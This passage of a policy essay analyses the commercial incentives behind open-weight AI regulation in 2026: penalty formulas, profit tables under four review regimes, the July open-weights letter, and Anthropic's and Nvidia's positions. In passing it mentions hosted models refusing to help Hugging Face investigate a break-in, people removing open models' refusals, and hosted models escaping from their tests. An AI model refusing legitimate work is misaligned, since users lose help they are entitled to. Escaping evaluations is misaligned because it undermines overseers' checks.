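Qiu and colleagues also give a formula for the penalty at which a generalist would be indifferent between closing its model and meeting the threshold:

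p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

A regulator shouldn't use this formula to set a penalty, because it assumes that the model ends up performing equally well whether it is open or closed, although the specialist can hardly improve a closed model. In the weak-model case, the formula gives 0.195, but 0.05 is enough in the worked example, and comparing the payoffs directly gives about 0.034. The error is smaller for strong models, which specialists improve proportionally less.

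The assumed cost of preparing a release also matters. For the strong model, that cost is 0.6, more than the generalist's share of the revenue. Without this cost, the generalist would earn about 0.50 from the open model. It would still prefer to stay closed, but a penalty of about 0.42 would now be enough to make it release the model openly.

The game has only one generalist, so it leaves out competitors such as Kimi that could take the generalist's customers. It also treats openness as good and ignores harm to third parties, so it can't show how strict a safety rule should be. Nvidia's main reward for publishing is chip sales, which would make its ε much larger than reputation alone would. A regulator that ignored this would overestimate the penalty needed to make Nvidia publish.

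The European exemption probably changes few decisions about releasing strong models. It spares developers two kinds of paperwork, which saves them little compared with the revenue from a good hosted model, and it doesn't apply to the largest models.

### One company under four regimes

An exemption from a long review before release is worth much more than an exemption from paperwork. Suppose a company has its own cloud, a new model near the frontier and an older, smaller model. It can publish the new model's weights, publish only the older model's weights and sell access to the new one, or offer both only through its cloud.

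Suppose the first option would earn the company $920 million in the first year, the second $1,000 million and the third $960 million. The second earns the most because the older model attracts developers to the company's cloud while customers still pay for the best model. Reviewing the best model would cost $100 million, with $20 million for tests and $80 million for a month of lost business. The older model needs no review because existing free models can already do everything it can.

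The fourth regime has a stricter test for open weights, which costs $40 million, takes two months and ends in a refusal three times out of ten. After a refusal, the company publishes the older model and hosts the best one. These are the company's expected profits in millions of dollars:

| Regime | Publish the best | Publish the older, host the best | Host both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 920 | **1,000** | 960 |
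| Review, with open models exempt | **920** | 900 | 860 |
| Equal testing for all | 820 | **900** | 860 |
| Approval, stricter for open weights | 744 | **900** | 860 |

Only the exemption changes the company's decision. Without any rule, the company would keep its best model on its own servers, where it could fix a dangerous fault. The exemption makes it $20 million more profitable to publish that model without a review. Equal testing costs the company $100 million, but it would still keep the model on its own servers.

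The exemption has this effect because hosting the best model was worth only $80 million more than publishing it, which is less than the cost of a review. For Anthropic or OpenAI, the difference would be billions of dollars, so no plausible exemption would persuade them to publish their best models. The exemption matters most for companies such as Meta and Amazon, which are close enough to the frontier to face a review but have other ways to make money from a free model.

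A company like Nvidia might choose differently. If extra chip sales raised the value of publishing the best model to $1,200 million, the company would publish it under the first three regimes. Under the fourth, applying for permission would be worth $940 million on average, slightly more than the $900 million from publishing the older model. The company would decide not to apply only if it expected the authority to refuse more than half the time. A strict test doesn't have to end open releases by companies that benefit greatly from them, provided most models pass.

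The start-up in the opening example would pay $20 million for an ordinary review and lose $2.5 million to the delay, which leaves $7.5 million of its $30 million. The stricter test would cost $40 million, so publication would be a certain loss. If the start-up's model could be dangerous, the government would do better to pay for the test than to waive it, because the danger doesn't depend on the size of the company.

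Requiring approval also puts more commercial risk on open developers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a June essay in which Amodei wrote that the release of unsafe frontier models "should be blocked or reversed". Only blocking works for an open model, so the developer bears all of the rule's commercial risk before it has earned anything.

### The July letter

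These commercial effects were behind much of the argument in July 2026, when officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 22 July, the Little Tech Association, a group of start-ups, asked the White House not to cut off access to them. It argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few dominant American providers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

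Two days later, Microsoft and 24 other companies and groups published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The first signatories included Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Huang promoted the letter in his first post on X. Besides their claims about security, the signatories made three economic arguments:

- Access. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can use advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task.
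- Competition. When many organisations can offer the same model, clouds, chipmakers and software companies have to compete as well as developers.
- Control. Customers keep their data and what they have built, and can leave a supplier.

The letter's signers asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a common technique and wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying. The letter came out four days after reports that the government was reviving plans for a ban, but it didn't mention China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out.

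The argument about access is the strongest of the three, since using a free model costs less than training one. The argument about competition holds for hosting, where any cloud can offer a model like Nemotron. It is weaker for chips, because customers could gain many models to choose from and still have only one main hardware supplier.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the signatories at first. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) described them as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the same day, counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google also joined within days. Potential gains from a crackdown therefore seem too simple an explanation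 for the companies' initial absence.

By 28 July, the letter had 77 signatories, not including Amazon or Anthropic. Amazon is on the longer list that Microsoft later posted, along with SpaceX and AMD, Nvidia's rival in chips, but Anthropic never signed. AI Central's *Cui Bono* puts the total at more than 270 within two weeks of publication.

### Anthropic's reply to the charge of protectionism

Some critics concluded that Anthropic wanted to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for such a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing models.

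He agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and partly about competition, but not about the benefit to defenders. Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

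This answers the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban, but not the wider accusation that its policies would help its business. AI Central notes that chip controls and action against distillation protect investment in frontier models. If both worked, Moonshot would find it harder to offer a cheap alternative to Claude.

The third measure led to a second argument, about regulatory capture. Critics of AI regulation often use this term to mean that established companies shape rules that keep new ones out. In August, Amodei answered this charge in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker on X, writing that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited the exemptions in California's laws, stricter tests at the frontier, and a limit on the pace of only the very best models.

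Under California's SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue still has reporting duties if it trains a frontier model. He was wrong to write that the law completely exempts companies below that level. But these duties are light and few small companies train frontier models, so his broader point about the law still holds.

The effect of a speed limit for the best models is harder to judge. It would let open developers catch up, which would cost Anthropic money. But it would also ease the pressure on the leading labs to outspend one another, which could make their business more comfortable.

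Mishcon de Reya says the right structure is a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers, and that AI labs shouldn't set the threshold alone. This is the best answer to the charge of regulatory capture. A threshold low enough to cover harmless models from Anthropic's competitors will protect Anthropic, whatever Amodei intended. Anthropic's interest matters much less if independent testers set the threshold according to what a model can do.

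### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia wants open models because they help it sell chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that open models could bring Nvidia new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. A ban on Kimi and Qwen would have removed the strongest open competitors to Nvidia's own Nemotron models, yet Nvidia opposed a ban, which suggests that its chips matter much more to it than its models do.

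Other signatories had different reasons. Replit, which sells programming tools based on other companies' models, wanted cheaper models. Its head of AI, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Palantir had just expanded a partnership with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies. OpenAI's reasons were less obvious, since it earns most of its money from closed models. It had recently had to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6, and Forlini suggests it may have feared a government that decides which models companies can offer.

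Open models could lower the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. Axios described how a larger supply of models could make AI more like a commodity and reduce both companies' margins as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since gone public, raising $81.3 billion in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It now has many more shareholders who would lose money if customers moved to free models.

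On 3 December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that open models are important to its freedom to innovate (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Both principles would help Nvidia. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

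Warren's accusation was about chips reaching China. If true, it is a good reason to doubt what Nvidia tells Congress about its customers, since Nvidia knows much more about them than Congress does. It has little bearing on whether open models help researchers find flaws, which anyone can check from published research.

A financial interest gives a company a reason to make an argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Hugging Face did use an open model to investigate a break-in after hosted models refused, which supports Nvidia's case, and nobody can recall published weights, which supports Anthropic's. A financial interest mostly affects which facts a company leaves out. Nvidia has little reason to dwell on how easily people can remove a model's refusals, and Anthropic has little reason to dwell on hosted models that escape from their tests.

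Statements against a company's interest deserve extra weight. The signatories of the July letter conceded that altered versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei said a ban on Chinese models would be useless against his main security concerns, although it would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Neither side had a commercial reason to make these points, except perhaps to seem fair.

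A developer's interest in the outcome matters most when nobody else can check its claims. If it reports the results of its own private safety test, others have to take its word, whether it wants to publish a model or stop a competitor from publishing one. Independent tests are the remedy in both cases, and the two sides are fairly close on this. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* reports that Huang's written statement for the December hearings called for "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models. He and Amodei still disagree about what should happen to an open model that fails those tests.

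### Concentration of power

If strict rules stopped companies from publishing strong models, everyone who wanted one would have to rent it from a few sellers. Those sellers could raise prices, refuse customers or change what the model will discuss. Officials could also put pressure on three or four companies more easily than on thousands of people with their own copies. These risks are a serious reason to keep any ban on publication narrow, even though an estimate of how many attacks a rule prevents doesn't include them.

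Lax rules wouldn't necessarily spread power widely, though. Training a model near the frontier costs so much that most of the strong American open models could soon come from a few rich companies. Amodei argues that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, and that open weights mainly shift some of it to whoever has the most compute. He names hardware companies as possible winners. Nvidia is a hardware company, and it is also buying Hugging Face.

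He underestimates how much open weights limit their developer's power. Nvidia can't raise the price of a copy of Nemotron that a hospital already has, or switch it off. Many thousands of companies could afford to run a model as large as Kimi K3, far more than could afford to train one. Open weights give these medium-sized organisations an alternative to the closed labs, even if open weights do less for everyone else.

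An open-weight developer's power comes mostly from its control over future models. Nvidia decides whether there will be a Nemotron 5, which chips it runs best on and what its licence allows. If Nvidia stopped publishing, a company that had built its products on Nemotron would keep its old copy, but that copy could be badly out of date within a year. Competition between open developers limits this power better than openness alone. Chinese developers supply much of that competition, so a general ban on their models would strengthen Nvidia and Amazon as well as the closed labs.

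How much a safety rule concentrates power depends largely on how many models it blocks. A ban on models that exceed a measured limit for biological weapons capability would affect very few, and their developers could often remove the dangerous knowledge and publish a new version. A ban on every open model near the frontier would leave customers with only hosted models at that level, so it would need much stronger evidence of danger.

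Governments can also reduce concentration without weakening safety tests. They could pay for small developers' tests and set a deadline for each review, so that a company with little cash doesn't fail while it waits. The public computing power that the signatories requested would help with a larger obstacle, because training a strong model usually costs far more than testing it. More immediately, competition authorities could make Huang's promise to keep Hugging Face open to everyone a binding condition of Nvidia's purchase of the company.
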